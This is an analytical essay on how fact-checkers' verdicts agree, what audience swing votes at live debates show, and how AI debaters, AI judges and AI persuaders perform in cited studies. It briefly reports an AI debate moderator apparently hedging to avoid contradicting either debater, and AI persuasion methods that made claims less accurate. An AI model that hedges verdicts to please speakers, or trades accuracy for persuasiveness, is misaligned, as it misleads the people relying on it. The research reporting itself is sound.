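The single contradiction was the claim about Ben Carson, and Lee and colleagues conclude that agreement was high. Some of these adjustments are clearly fair. The 57 pairs that differed in a key fact were not about the same claim, and leaving them out raises the share of identical ratings to 75%. The 98 cases with extra labels differ mostly in vocabulary. But the 59 differences in focus involve judgement. Snopes rated a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise as False. PolitiFact rated a similar claim Mostly False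 rather than False, because the budgets for members' offices had gone up. Both articles give the same answer on whether salaries rose, but comparing only the ratings would record a disagreement.

All these comparisons depend on claims that two organisations both happened to choose. Fact-checkers are more likely to overlap on famous falsehoods than on obscure half-truths, so agreement on shared claims may well overstate agreement on the rest. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, avoided this problem by giving three professional fact-checkers the same 207 news articles. Facebook's software had selected the articles for reasons such as wide sharing or signs that they might be false. All three fact-checkers chose the same label (true, misleading, false or can't tell) for 49.3% of the articles, two of the three agreed on another 42.0%,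 and each chose a different label for the remaining 8.7%. The kappa was 0.38. When the fact-checkers scored accuracy on a finer scale, their scores correlated on average at 0.69 for non-political articles and 0.56 for political ones.

These figures are low partly because Facebook had selected doubtful material, which requires the most judgment from fact-checkers. A wrong year for a law is simple to rate. But if a politician gives a correct figure and leaves out the fact that explains it, a fact-checker has to decide how much the accuracy makes up for the omission, and no rating scale specifies that. Lim adds that politicians sometimes make their wording ambiguous on purpose. Broad political questions cause similar problems. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier study, Marietta, Barker and Bowser's *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics*, in which three fact-checkers agreed that climate change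 exists but disagreed about the national debt. Only one of them, PolitiFact, had assessed the influence of racism.

Allen, Arechar and colleagues also asked 1,128 members of the public to rate the articles after reading only the headline and opening. The average rating from 22 people, balanced by party and told who had published each article, had a correlation of 0.66 with the fact-checkers' average score. The fact-checkers' individual ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with each other. Averaging cancels out individual errors, and only the first figure uses averages, so the comparison doesn't show that the public did better than the professionals. The results suggest that a mixed group of ordinary people can judge accuracy reasonably well when nobody is trying to persuade them.

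### Whether agreement shows that the verdicts are right

When fact-checkers disagree about a factual claim, at least one of them has made a mistake or read the claim differently, but they can also agree and all be wrong. This point was part of a dispute that began when two political scientists criticized the whole practice of fact-checking.

Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, criticise fact-checkers for treating a statement that contains several facts as a single fact, and for rating predictions. They trace both habits to an assumption that facts are unambiguous and therefore not open to real political debate. A fact-checker who assumes this will see a politician with a different interpretation as more or less a liar. They also criticise fact-checkers for rating simple claims about causes.

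Amazeen replied that they had repeated the selection problem they complained about, by taking examples from news organisations that don't check facts regularly or consistently. She also said that they had not measured how common the bad practices were, a gap she meant her figures on agreement to fill. She reasoned that if organisations working separately reach the same conclusion, they are probably right.

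Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, answered that shared political bias could explain the agreement just as easily as shared access to the truth. He also noted that Amazeen's sample contained very few claims that fact-checkers had rated true, which makes agreement by chance more likely. Suppose two fact-checkers each rate 95 claims in 100 as false. If they assigned those ratings at random, they would still agree on about 90.5% of claims, so 95% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.47. Amazeen had partly anticipated this worry by calculating Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa, and got 0.66, which she considered high enough.

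Uscinski is right that agreement can't establish accuracy by itself, particularly as fact-checkers read each other's work. PolitiFact's staff had the Snopes article on DMX when they reached their own verdict. In a small independent test by Markowitz and colleagues, the four authors each researched ten statements that the Post and PolitiFact had both checked, without consulting any published fact-checks. All four reached the same conclusion on eight. On the other two, three agreed and the fourth leaned towards false but thought the evidence too ambiguous. Copying is therefore an unlikely explanation for those ten verdicts, although the four academics could share the journalists' political outlook.

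The objection about causes applies to the motion about speed cameras. A fact-checker could confirm the number of crashes from police records, but would need something like the comparison with neighbouring towns to say what caused them. Such comparisons sometimes exist, so Uscinski and Butler go too far if they mean that no causal claim can be checked. But a verdict about a cause usually depends on more interpretation than a verdict about a number. Amazeen's figures don't separate the two, so they can't show that fact-checkers handle both equally well.

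### Why a tally of false claims is not a rate of falsehood

A politician's overall fact-checking record depends partly on which statements were checked, so it can be a misleading measure of honesty, though readers often use it as one. Suppose two politicians each make 1,000 checkable statements, of which 100 are false. A fact-checker checks 50 from each, choosing the first politician's statements because they sound wrong and the second's at random. Of the 50 checked, 40 of the first politician's statements turn out to be false, compared with five of the second's. The scorecards will show 80% false and 10% false, although the two politicians are equally accurate and every verdict is correct.

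According to Ballotpedia's summary of work by the political scientist Eric Ostermeier, PolitiFact gave its two lowest ratings to 39% of the statements it checked by Republican officeholders in 2010, compared with 12% for Democrats. Republicans may have said more false things, or PolitiFact's staff may have chosen their statements differently, and the ratings alone can't show which. The Center for Media and Public Affairs compared PolitiFact's ratings with the Washington Post's over the same ten weeks of the 2012 presidential campaign. It found that PolitiFact rated Republican statements false at almost twice the rate of Democratic ones, while the Post's ratings were more even.

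Even the overall share of true ratings depends on which claims fact-checkers choose to check. Lee and colleagues found that 28.65% of Snopes's articles ended in a rating of True or Mostly True, compared with 10.95% of PolitiFact's. PolitiFact looks for statements that sound wrong, while Snopes more often confirms things that readers find hard to believe, so the difference doesn't show that internet rumours are more reliable than politicians.

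To measure how often a speaker's claims are false, researchers need either all of the claims or a random sample of them. They can get this more easily for an AI system than for a politician, because they can record whole conversations and have software score every claim. A collection of a chatbot's most striking errors doesn't show how often it is wrong, for the same reason that a politician's scorecard doesn't: the claims are neither a complete set nor a random sample.

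### Accurate stories that did more harm than flagged ones

Some misleading stories contain nothing false, so checking more claims would not catch them. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) tried to measure how much such stories discouraged Americans from getting a Covid vaccine, compared with posts that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation.

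The researchers treated a story's impact as a combination of how many people saw it and how much it changed the minds of those who did. In experiments with 18,725 participants, they showed people vaccine stories and measured the effect on their stated intention to get vaccinated. According to VaccineNation, the best predictor of a harmful effect was how strongly a story implied that vaccines were a health risk. The researchers then combined ratings from members of the public with machine learning to estimate the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links, and added data on how many Facebook users had seen them.

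The flagged posts did more damage per view, but few people saw them. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* reports that unflagged stories that encouraged doubts about vaccines had 46 times as much total impact as the flagged posts. One Chicago Tribune story reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after getting a Covid vaccine, and that a federal health agency was investigating. More than 50 million Facebook users saw it, according to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*. It got more than six times as many views as all the flagged content combined.

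The Tribune's headline was accurate, but the death it reported was very weak evidence that the vaccine was dangerous. When tens of millions of people get a vaccine, some healthy ones will die within two weeks even if the vaccine is safe. A fact-checker who rated the headline by its wording would still have to call it true, as with the crash figures in the town debate.

To arrive at the figure of 46, the researchers measured what participants said they intended to do after reading a sample of stories, used a model to predict the effects of most of the 13,206 links, and assumed that Facebook users would respond much as the participants had. People scrolling through a feed may pay less attention than participants in an experiment, which would shrink the effects of both kinds of story. The ratio would stay the same if both shrank by the same proportion. The researchers also made an exploratory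 estimate that as many as 3 million more Americans might have got vaccinated if they had not seen the sceptical content. This estimate is less certain than the ratio because it also depends on how intentions translate into actual vaccinations.

### What corrections change

A correct verdict may also have little effect on how people vote. During the 2014 US election campaign, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler had one group read condensed PolitiFact articles over several weeks, while a control group read other news. The fact-checks raised knowledge of the relevant facts by 11 percentage points, according to the American Press Institute. According to Ballotpedia's summary, the fact-checks had no significant effect on attitudes towards politicians.

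Later experiments with individual candidates produced the same split between factual beliefs and support. During the 2017 French presidential campaign, Barrera and colleagues (2020), in *Facts, Alternative Facts, and Fact Checking in Times of Post-Truth Politics*, showed voters misleading claims about immigration by the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen, official figures on the same subject, or both. The figures made voters' beliefs more accurate but didn't reduce support for her. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Nyhan and colleagues (2020) tested corrections of claims Trump made in a 2016 convention speech and a 2016 debate. Even his supporters' beliefs became more accurate, but their opinion of him didn't measurably change. Researchers who tested fact-checks during the 2020 US campaign also found that they made beliefs more accurate.

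Corrections usually make people's beliefs modestly more accurate, though the effect fades with time. Some early research suggested that corrections backfire and make people hold a false belief more firmly, but Allen, Arechar and colleagues note that later work has not supported this.

Voters can change their beliefs without changing whom they support, for ordinary reasons. A voter may back a candidate because of a dozen issues, so learning that one statistic was wrong removes only a small part of the case. Supporters may also have already assumed that politicians exaggerate. Barrera and colleagues suggest that correcting a claim about immigration also keeps voters thinking about immigration, Le Pen's strongest subject. In a debate scored by votes, an audience could therefore accept every correction a speaker makes and still shift more votes to the other side.

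Fact-checking may affect speakers more than their audiences. Ballotpedia describes another experiment by Nyhan and Reifler, in which they sent a group of state legislators letters warning that a negative fact-check could harm their reputations. Journalists and fact-checkers later questioned fewer claims by those legislators than by others who had received no letter. The legislators may have become more accurate, or they may have made fewer checkable claims.

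### Verdicts from AI systems

Software can check far more claims than journalists can, and researchers have tested whether it reaches the same verdicts. In *Debating Truth*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used 500 claims from a collection drawn from the work of 50 fact-checking organisations. The software had to classify each claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence, or subject to conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. Given evidence that people had gathered, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the right category for 81.6% of claims. Given evidence that software had retrieved from the web, it was right for 63.8%, making about twice as many mistakes.

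Systems sometimes reached the wrong verdict even when they had retrieved the right evidence. An earlier system rejected the claim that 52% of Nigeria's population lives in urban areas because it relied on a 2008 figure of 36%, even though it had also retrieved the newer figure.

He and colleagues tried to prevent such oversights by having two AI debaters argue over the evidence for up to three rounds while a third model moderated. They got the idea from PolitiFact, whose editors argue over ratings in "star chamber" sessions. At first the debates made the verdicts worse. With retrieved evidence, a small untrained moderator was right about only 53.8% of the claims. It gave the verdict "not enough evidence" to 25.0% of the claims that belonged in another category. It was right in 69% of the debates that ended after one round but only 31% of those that went to three, probably in part because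 harder claims led to longer debates.

The authors suspect that the moderator was avoiding contradicting either debater. This mistake helps the side that is wrong, because it makes a refuted claim look like an open question. After training on 3,068 AI-generated debates with known verdicts, the moderator wrongly reported insufficient evidence for only 0.4% of claims, and its accuracy rose to 72.8%. But it reached the right verdict with adequate evidence for only 54.4% of claims.

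*Beyond Detection* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes ED2D, a fact-checking system that uses the outcome of a debate as its verdict. One team of AI debaters argues that a claim is true and another argues that it is false, using material retrieved from sources such as Wikipedia. AI judges then score both teams on factuality, sources, reasoning, clarity and ethics, and the higher total determines whether the system labels the claim real or fake. For each quality, the two teams' scores must add up to seven, which rules out a tie. Because the designers require every debate to have a winner, ED2D can't declare the evidence insufficient.

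Debate judges can weigh considerations that have nothing to do with whether a claim is true. In one debate about whether flushing a toilet with the lid open releases pathogens into the air, the judges favoured the affirmative team partly for its appeal to the precautionary principle. That principle is a reason to close the lid when the danger is uncertain, but it isn't evidence about whether flushing releases pathogens.

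ED2D's verdicts matched Snopes's on 77.9% of 448 claims that Snopes had checked in the first half of 2025. The match rate was 60.0% for GPT-4o, the model ED2D was built on, when it answered directly, and would have been 56% for a system that called every claim false. Han and colleagues then tested the explanations on 200 people, each of whom judged ten true and ten false claims. Some saw only the claims, while others also saw ED2D's verdict and debate, the Snopes article, or both. Half of the participants judged claims that ED2D had classified correctly, and the rest judged claims it had misclassified. The table shows how often participants judged the claims correctly.

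| What people saw | False claims, ED2D right | True claims, ED2D right | False claims, ED2D wrong | True claims, ED2D wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 63.6% | 67.4% | 59.6% | 68.8% |
| ED2D's explanation | 80.4% | 81.2% | 42.0% | 52.0% |
| The Snopes article | 85.6% | 88.8% | 81.2% | 82.8% |
| Both | 88.0% | 92.4% | 68.0% | 75.6% |

ED2D's explanations raised people's accuracy by 14 to 17 percentage points when the system was right and lowered it by 17 to 18 points when it was wrong. There was therefore no sign that its correct explanations were more persuasive than its wrong ones, although each group contained only 25 people and the claims ED2D got wrong may have been more confusing to begin with. Participants had received a warning that some explanations might come from an unreliable AI system, and they were offered bonuses for correct answers. Even when people also had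 the Snopes article, a wrong explanation from ED2D cancelled at least half of the improvement the article produced on its own.

The comparison favours Snopes, because Han and colleagues used its ratings as the ground truth. Anyone who copied the verdict in the Snopes article would have been counted as right every time.

On balance, ED2D still helped, because it was right more often than wrong. Weighting the results by how often it was right gives an average gain of roughly 8 points across all 448 claims, compared with about 21 for the Snopes articles. People who had read its correct explanations also showed some sign of learning. When they later judged ten new claims without help, they got 75.9% right, compared with 66.9% for people who had seen no explanations.

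Both sets of researchers built their systems on models released in 2024, and current models are much more capable, so the accuracy figures probably understate what AI fact-checkers can now do. A more accurate system would mislead fewer readers, but its remaining errors wouldn't necessarily be easier to spot.

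## What audience votes at live debates show

Several series of live debates have published their audience votes for years, so there are now hundreds of outcomes to examine. The votes record which side gained support during the debate. They are weaker evidence that this side argued better, and almost no evidence that it was right.

### How the organisers count

Open to Debate began in 2006 as Intelligence Squared U.S. and has held nearly 400 debates. Before the speakers start, everyone in the audience votes for the motion, against it or undecided, and Open to Debate keeps the totals secret until the end. The two sides give opening statements, argue directly with each other, take questions from the audience and make two-minute closing statements. Then the audience votes again, and the side with the larger swing in its favor wins.

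The organisation stopped holding votes for a while during the pandemic, when it had no live audiences. In WNYC's *Featuring 'Open to Debate'*, a 2026 radio interview, the moderator John Donvan said it brought them back because the debates had lost some of their energy when nobody was competing for votes, and because the organisers liked the data.

The Munk Debates, which a Canadian foundation has run in Toronto since 2008, also poll the audience twice and decide the winner by the swing. So does the Soho Forum in New York. Its director, Gene Epstein, writes in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results* that the Forum's app counts only people who vote both times. Without this precaution, a side could gain share simply because some of its opponents went home early.

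### Winning with most of the room opposed

Suppose 100 people vote on a motion to make their city's buses free. Each row of the table shows where one group of voters ended up.

| Vote before the debate | For afterwards | Against afterwards | Undecided afterwards | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | 14 | 5 | 1 | 20 |
| Against | 13 | 50 | 2 | 65 |
| Undecided | 6 | 7 | 2 | 15 |
| Total after | 33 | 62 | 5 | 100 |

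The side for the motion goes from 20 votes to 33, a swing of 13 points. The side against drops from 65 to 62. The supporters therefore win the debate, although 62 people in 100 still oppose free buses.

The side for the motion won despite being slightly less persuasive per person, because it had more than three times as many opponents to convert as supporters to lose. It converted 13 of the 65 initial opponents (20%), while the side against converted 5 of the 20 initial supporters (25%) and gained more of the undecided voters.

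*Winning a Debate* examines 88 Intelligence Squared debates for which the organisers published how individual voters moved between the camps. In six of them, the official winner converted a smaller proportion of both its opponents and the undecided voters than the loser did. In one of the six, a 2018 debate on the motion that safe spaces are dangerous, the side for the motion won over 44% of its opponents and 39% of the undecided voters, while the side against won over 26% and 33%. But the side for had started with 57% of the vote and the side against with 25%, so the side for lost more voters to its opponents than it gained from them. It finished down 1 point, while the side against rose by 10 and won.

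In the seven debates where the side for the motion started with at least 60%, it won only once. Seven is a small sample, and most sides start between 20% and 50%, where the analysis finds no obvious bias. Judging by the proportions converted wouldn't be neutral either, since a side that starts with half the vote nearly always wins on that measure. If organisers counted only the final vote, the side the audience favoured on arrival would usually win.

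When a motion is factual, scoring by swing handicaps whichever side the audience already believes, which will often be the true one. If 90% of an audience accepts that people have landed on the Moon, speakers who defend the landings can gain at most 10 points, and their opponents will probably win if they make a few people doubt. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *Krikorian-Caplan Debate Results* that you can't lose if you defend a position that nobody in the room accepts at the start. That is strictly true only if nobody starts undecided, but debaters who want to win on swing still have an incentive to look for an audience that disagrees with them.

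Familiar arguments have a similar disadvantage, because they have already influenced the first vote. According to a post on Econlib, an economics website, the best way to gain votes is to make a point that instantly sounds good and that the audience rarely hears. The crash figures in the town debate fit this description.

### Undecided voters and tactical voters

Undecided voters often determine the winner. At an Open to Debate event on the motion that Western democracy is threatening suicide, 8% of the audience switched from for to against and 8% switched the other way, according to Open to Debate's *Thoughts From The Lectern*. The side for the motion won because it got most of the undecided voters, whose share of the audience fell from 28% to 6%.

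When many people start undecided, both sides can gain. In a debate on replacing private health insurance with Medicare for All, a single public insurance plan for Americans, support rose from 36% to 40% and opposition from 35% to 51%. A forum post about the result is titled *In-depth exposure to both sides' arguments reduces support for "Medicare For All"*, although the share in favour rose. The title is accurate only if support is measured relative to opposition, since supporters went from 1 point ahead to 11 points behind.

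Some of these voters may not have been undecided. Caplan quotes another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who doubted that 30% of one audience could have no view on whether it is wrong to pay for sex. Someone who leans one way, ticks "undecided" to be fair-minded and then votes the way they already leaned counts as a convert. Real uncertainty is more plausible on some other subjects. Before a 2026 debate in Canada on whether AI will enhance or diminish the human experience, about 42% of the audience was uncertain, according to Castanet's *Debaters, audience test AI's influence on the human experience*.

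Other voters misreport their first opinion on purpose. Someone who opposes a motion can vote for it beforehand and against it afterwards, which takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. In an audience of 200, three people doing this would put the opposing side 3 points ahead even if nobody had changed their mind.

Before a December debate at the Soho Forum, the side against the motion published an online message proposing this tactic. That side then won by 2.43 points. Epstein doubts that the message affected the result, because few people read it and he thinks tactical voters on the two sides tend to cancel out. He still labelled the result "open to question". He treats any margin below 5 points as a dead heat, and 14 of the Forum's first 60 debates had margins that small.

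### How many people move, and for how long

A swing is a net figure, so more people can change their votes than it shows. In the bus example, 34 out of 100 people changed their vote, but the swing was only 13 points. Open to Debate's *What We Do* says that 32% of an audience changes its mind on average. An earlier figure from the organisation, in PCMA's *How to Use Debate to Boost Audience Engagement*, was 47% across more than 170 debates. The difference may depend on whether people who started undecided count as having changed their minds. Swings are much smaller than either figure. An analysis of 119 debates that Open to Debate published found an average shift of 10.3 points towards the winner among people who had taken a side.

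Even organisers confuse a side's net gain with the share of the audience who changed their minds. After one side gained 16 points, Open to Debate wrote that 16% of the audience had changed their minds. If the same people voted both times, at least 16% must have done so, but the true share could be far higher.

In the same analysis, the median shift was 15.3 points on scientific and technical motions and 7.6 on political ones. The analysis suggests that audiences know least about science and technology and have fewer party loyalties to guide them. If so, audiences move most on the subjects where they are least able to judge what they hear. These are also the subjects where a motion is most likely to have a factual answer.

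The audiences also selected themselves, according to the analysis. People who buy a ticket to hear an opposing view may be unusually willing to change their minds, or they may be fans of one of the speakers, so the same speeches might produce a different swing among the general public. Two recent Munk audiences moved in nearly opposite directions. In November 2023, one in Toronto moved 14 points against the motion that liberalism gets the big questions right. Three years later, one in New York moved 28 points against the motion that liberalism has failed America. The motions aren't exact opposites and the speakers were different, but the two results suggest opposite conclusions about liberalism.

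None of these events has a control group. People who spend an hour and three-quarters thinking about a subject might answer a second poll differently no matter what the speakers said.

The second vote also comes minutes after the closing statements, and there is no later vote, so the swing doesn't measure how opinions change afterward. The effect of a debate may fade, as the effect of a correction does, or a listener who resisted an argument that night may accept it a month later.

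### Project Debater against Harish Natarajan

In February 2019, IBM's AI debating system, Project Debater, debated Harish Natarajan, a former European debating champion, on stage in San Francisco over whether governments should subsidise preschools. Both sides had 15 minutes to prepare. The system had no internet connection and drew on about 10 billion stored sentences from newspapers and magazines. It argued for subsidies mostly with data. Natarajan answered that subsidies were a politically motivated giveaway to middle-class families whose children probably attended preschool already, and that the money would do more good elsewhere.

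The figures come from *Should we subsidise pre-schools?* (2019) in Felix, the student newspaper of Imperial College London, and from Synced (2019), a technology news site.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| For subsidies (Project Debater) | 79% | 62% | −17 points |
| Against subsidies (Natarajan) | 13% | 30% | +17 points |
| Undecided | 8% | 8% | 0 |

Natarajan won, gaining the 17 points that the system lost. VentureBeat (2019) misread these totals as 17% of the audience on each side changing their minds, and so reported an apparent draw.

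But the result may have depended more on the starting positions than on the speeches. Suppose the two had been equally persuasive and each had converted a quarter of the other's supporters, while the undecided voters stayed undecided. Natarajan would have gained about 20 points from the system's 79% and lost about 3 from his own 13%, finishing on 29.5%, close to his actual 30%. The totals fit this account about as well as one in which 17% of the audience moved to his side and nobody left it.

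Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans* reports a crowd of about 800, but only 416 people voted both before and after the debate, according to Government Technology. The swing was therefore a net movement of about 71 people.

The organisers also asked which speaker had done more to enrich the audience's knowledge. Almost 60% named Project Debater and about 20% named Natarajan. Listeners had also rated the system as more informative in a 2018 debate against Noa Ovadia, an Israeli national champion. The ratings show that an audience can find one speaker more informative and still move towards the other, but they don't establish that the system's facts were accurate.

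Whether governments should subsidise preschools depends partly on values, so no vote could have shown that the motion was true or false. The outcome didn't reflect majority opinion on the policy either, since 62% of the voters still supported it. One debate was also weak evidence of how well the technology worked. The IBM team later assessed the system on 80 topics, and its leader, Noam Slonim, told Scientific American that it was still somewhat worse on average than expert human debaters. AI systems have improved greatly since then.

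### The Munk debate on AI as an existential threat

On 22 June 2023, the Munk Debates debated the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, and the AI researchers Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun argued against. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a swing of 3 points away from the motion. Mitchell and LeCun therefore won, although a large majority of voters still agreed with the motion afterwards.

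Munk Debates reported in a notice that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions. The 3-point swing alone doesn't support this, because it measures only the net change. The swing would also have been 3 points if 20% of the audience had switched to one side and 17% to the other.

The count also had a more basic problem. People who followed the debate reported that the voting system broke down at the end and that the organisers collected the second vote by email. This could have produced the whole swing without anyone changing their mind, if the two sides replied at different rates. For example, if 65% of the audience agreed with the motion throughout, and 50% of them replied compared with 57% of those who disagreed, agreement among voters would fall from 65% to 62%. Nobody has shown that this happened, but a difference of 3 points is too small to rule it out. The Munk Debates had also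 made a counting error in 2018, when they announced that the political strategist Steve Bannon had won over an audience, then corrected the result to no change the next day.

Even an accurate count would have revealed little about the danger, because the motion is mainly a forecast and the speakers were disagreeing about systems that nobody had built. The motion also doesn't specify how likely a catastrophe has to be before research "poses" a threat. Two people who both put the chance at 2% could vote on opposite sides, and a listener could switch sides during the evening by interpreting the motion differently, without changing their estimate. The result does show that the two sceptics didn't persuade most of the audience to give up its concern, and that the two worried scientists didn't increase it.

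### A language model against experienced debaters

One live debate isn't enough to separate a speaker's skill from luck with the motion and the crowd. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) reduced both problems by running 100 debates between Llama 3.1 405B, a language model Meta released in 2024, and 20 experienced human debaters. Each debate was a written exchange of six turns in the Oxford style, with one side for a motion and one against. Five independent raters, who didn't know who the debaters were, picked a winner for each debate and scored both sides from 0 to 100 on 11 qualities.

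The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth out of the 21 debaters on its average score. The percentage presumably refers to the 500 individual judgements, of which the model would have won 256, because 51.2% of 100 debates isn't a whole number. With that many judgements, chance alone could move the figure by 4 percentage points or more in either direction, so there is no sign that the model was more or less successful than its opponents.

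The raters generally scored the model higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on most measures of substance, such as evidence, originality and how convincing the arguments were. The model won about half of its debates. It should have won clearly more if polish alone decided them, which suggests that the raters gave a lot of weight to substance, or at least to how substantial the arguments seemed. They were scoring how good the evidence looked in the debate rather than whether it was accurate.

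The raters also gave their own opinion of each motion before and after reading. Their opinions tended to move towards the side they had picked as the winner, whether that side was the model or a human. The better debater may have changed their minds, but the cause could also run the other way. Someone already coming round to a position will find its defender more impressive, and someone who has just declared a winner may feel awkward about still disagreeing with that side. In either case, a rater's choice of winner and change of opinion aren't independent measures of the debate.

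Llama 3.1 is now an old model, so current systems would probably do better than its even record against people. Newer models have been more persuasive than expert humans in one-to-one text conversations. The pattern in the raters' opinions may hold for longer, because it concerns the readers rather than the model.

### Viewers' polls and false claims in election debates

Televised election debates allow a direct comparison of the two measures, because pollsters ask viewers who won and fact-checkers count the same speakers' false claims. CNN polled viewers after both US presidential debates of 2024, Donald Trump's with Joe Biden in June and his with Kamala Harris in September, and its fact-checker Daniel Dale counted false claims on both nights. Firstpost reported that in the September poll, run with the research firm SSRS, 63% of viewers said Harris had won and 37% said Trump had, with a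 margin of error of 5.3 points.

| Debate in 2024 | Viewers who said Trump won | Viewers who said his opponent won | Trump's false claims | Opponent's false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June, against Biden | 67% | 33% | More than 30 | At least 9 |
| September, against Harris | 37% | 63% | More than 30 | At least 1 |

Trump made far more false claims than his opponent in both debates, yet most viewers thought he won the first and lost the second. The number of false claims he made hardly changed, so it can't explain why viewers judged the two debates differently. Biden's hesitant delivery in June is a much more likely reason.

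False claims may still make a difference to viewers. The table covers only two debates, both involving Trump, and one news organisation produced every figure in it. Trump might have won the first by more, or lost the second by less, if he had been accurate. Testing whether accuracy generally helps would take dozens of debates between different speakers, with some allowance for party loyalty and delivery. Like any scorecard, the tallies also depend on which statements the fact-checker examined.

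Viewers can also change their view of who won without changing how they will vote. During a 2016 debate between Hillary Clinton and Trump, Open to Debate asked its live audience who was winning as the evening went on. Clinton's share rose by 44 points between the first vote and the last, and Trump's fell by 21. The organisers also asked which candidate people would vote for, and found no sign that the debate had changed anyone's choice.

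### Language models as judges of debates

Assembling a human audience is slow and expensive, so researchers often ask a language model to judge a debate instead. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) tested how closely such judgements match human ones. They collected 51 written debates, 38 between a person and an AI system and 13 between two AI systems. Five professional annotators scored the arguments on criteria such as whether the reasons were relevant and whether the speaker had answered objections, then named a winner. Four language models did the same.

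The models agreed poorly with the annotators. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0 to 0.6 depending on the model and the criterion, and no model averaged above about 0.3. De Wynter and Yuan call this near-chance agreement, but that fits the weakest model, Phi-3.5, better than it fits GPT-4o, which reached 0.6 on whether a speaker's reasons were consistent and relevant.

The models' judgments were also inconsistent with each other. A judge who gives one debater the higher total for argument strength should normally name that debater the winner. The human annotators did so 73% of the time and the models 55% on average, with DeepSeek R1 as low as 35%. The models almost never declared a draw, although the annotators judged 24% of the debates to be draws.

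On average, the models named the second player, usually the AI system, as the winner in 62% of debates, while the annotators did so in 37%. This gap could reflect a preference for AI-written arguments or for whoever speaks second. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, a separate study of debates between language models, found a significant bias towards the second debater when debaters took turns. Researchers can check for this bias by running each debate again with the speaking order reversed.

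That study also compared debates in which a model defended a position it already favoured with debates in which it argued against that position. The models were more persuasive when they defended the position they favoured, but judges who compared the arguments in pairs rated the ones against it as higher in quality. Training a system on quality ratings could therefore reward different arguments than training it on debate wins.

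The models agree poorly with people partly because people disagree with each other about who won. The five annotators largely agreed when they scored the arguments, for example on whether a reason was relevant or an objection had gone unanswered (kappa 0.86), but they agreed much less when they named the winner (0.41). A model that reproduced one annotator's choices perfectly would therefore get only a mediocre score against the other four. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025 and newer ones may do better, but this disagreement limits how well any judge can match people's choice of winner.

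de Wynter and Yuan also turned the debates into audio, with similar male voices for both speakers, and played them to 15 listeners. Those who didn't know that AI systems were involved said they had changed their position in 62% of cases. The figure was about 34% for listeners who knew that at least one speaker was an AI system but not which, and 35% for those who knew exactly which. Each group had only five people, so a couple of unusually stubborn or agreeable listeners could account for much of the gap. If it holds up in larger groups, the same speeches would produce different swings depending on what the organisers told the audience about the speakers. The San Francisco audience knew that Project Debater was a machine, whereas the raters in the Llama debates did not know which side was the model.

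## Experiments that measure both the persuasion and the accuracy of AI conversations

Live debates have no control group, and fact-checkers examine only some of what the speakers say. Researchers who test AI persuaders can avoid both problems because they assign participants to systems and record every message. In the largest of these experiments, the methods that made AI systems more persuasive usually also made them less accurate, but the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people.

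### How the experiments measure persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran three experiments with adults in the UK. Each participant went through four steps:

1. The participant rated a policy stance, such as that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They gave three ratings from 0 to 100: how far they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reversed the second rating so that a high number always meant agreement.
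2. Software chose at random whether the participant would talk to an AI system that argued for the stance or join a control group. Most of the control group chatted with an AI system about something harmless, such as dogs or office work.
3. The participant and the system exchanged between two and ten rounds of messages. The persuasive conversations averaged seven rounds and nine minutes.
4. The participant rated the stance again.

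The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, so it excludes any change that comes merely from having time to think. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, and the researchers adjust for each person's first rating to make the estimate more precise.

The software also chose at random which model the participant talked to, which of eight persuasion strategies the model used, and whether the model knew anything about the person, so the researchers could find out what made a conversation persuasive. They tested 19 models on 707 stances, and 42,357 people took part a total of 76,977 times. Giving the model information about the person moved opinion only about 0.4 points further. Conversation had a larger effect, since GPT-4o moved opinion by about 9 points in a conversation but only 6 with a single 200-word message.

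Participants could leave after two rounds without losing their fee, so most of them evidently didn't mind the discussion. But they had signed up for a paid survey, and people who come across a political chatbot in ordinary life may not stay for nine minutes.

### How software counts and scores the claims

More than 91,000 conversations contained too many claims to check by hand, so Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o list the checkable claims in each message from the persuading system, 466,769 in all. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, calculated the share of accurate claims in each conversation, and averaged those shares. A conversation with two claims therefore counts as much as one with 30, and a conversation with none is excluded.

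Two professional fact-checkers reviewed 198 of the messages to test the software. The software's counts correlated at 0.87 with the average of their counts, and its accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with the average of theirs. The two fact-checkers' counts correlated with each other at only about 0.78, and their accuracy scores at about 0.67. An average is easier to match than one person's judgement, but the software's results were clearly similar to the professionals'.

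These correlations are better evidence for comparisons between conditions than for the percentages, because the correlation would have been just as strong if the software had scored every message 10 points too high. All 198 messages also came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the test doesn't show that the software caught other models' errors equally well. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused the procedure and checked all its claims against the web as it stood on 1 August 2026, so a figure revised between a conversation and the check could count as an error.

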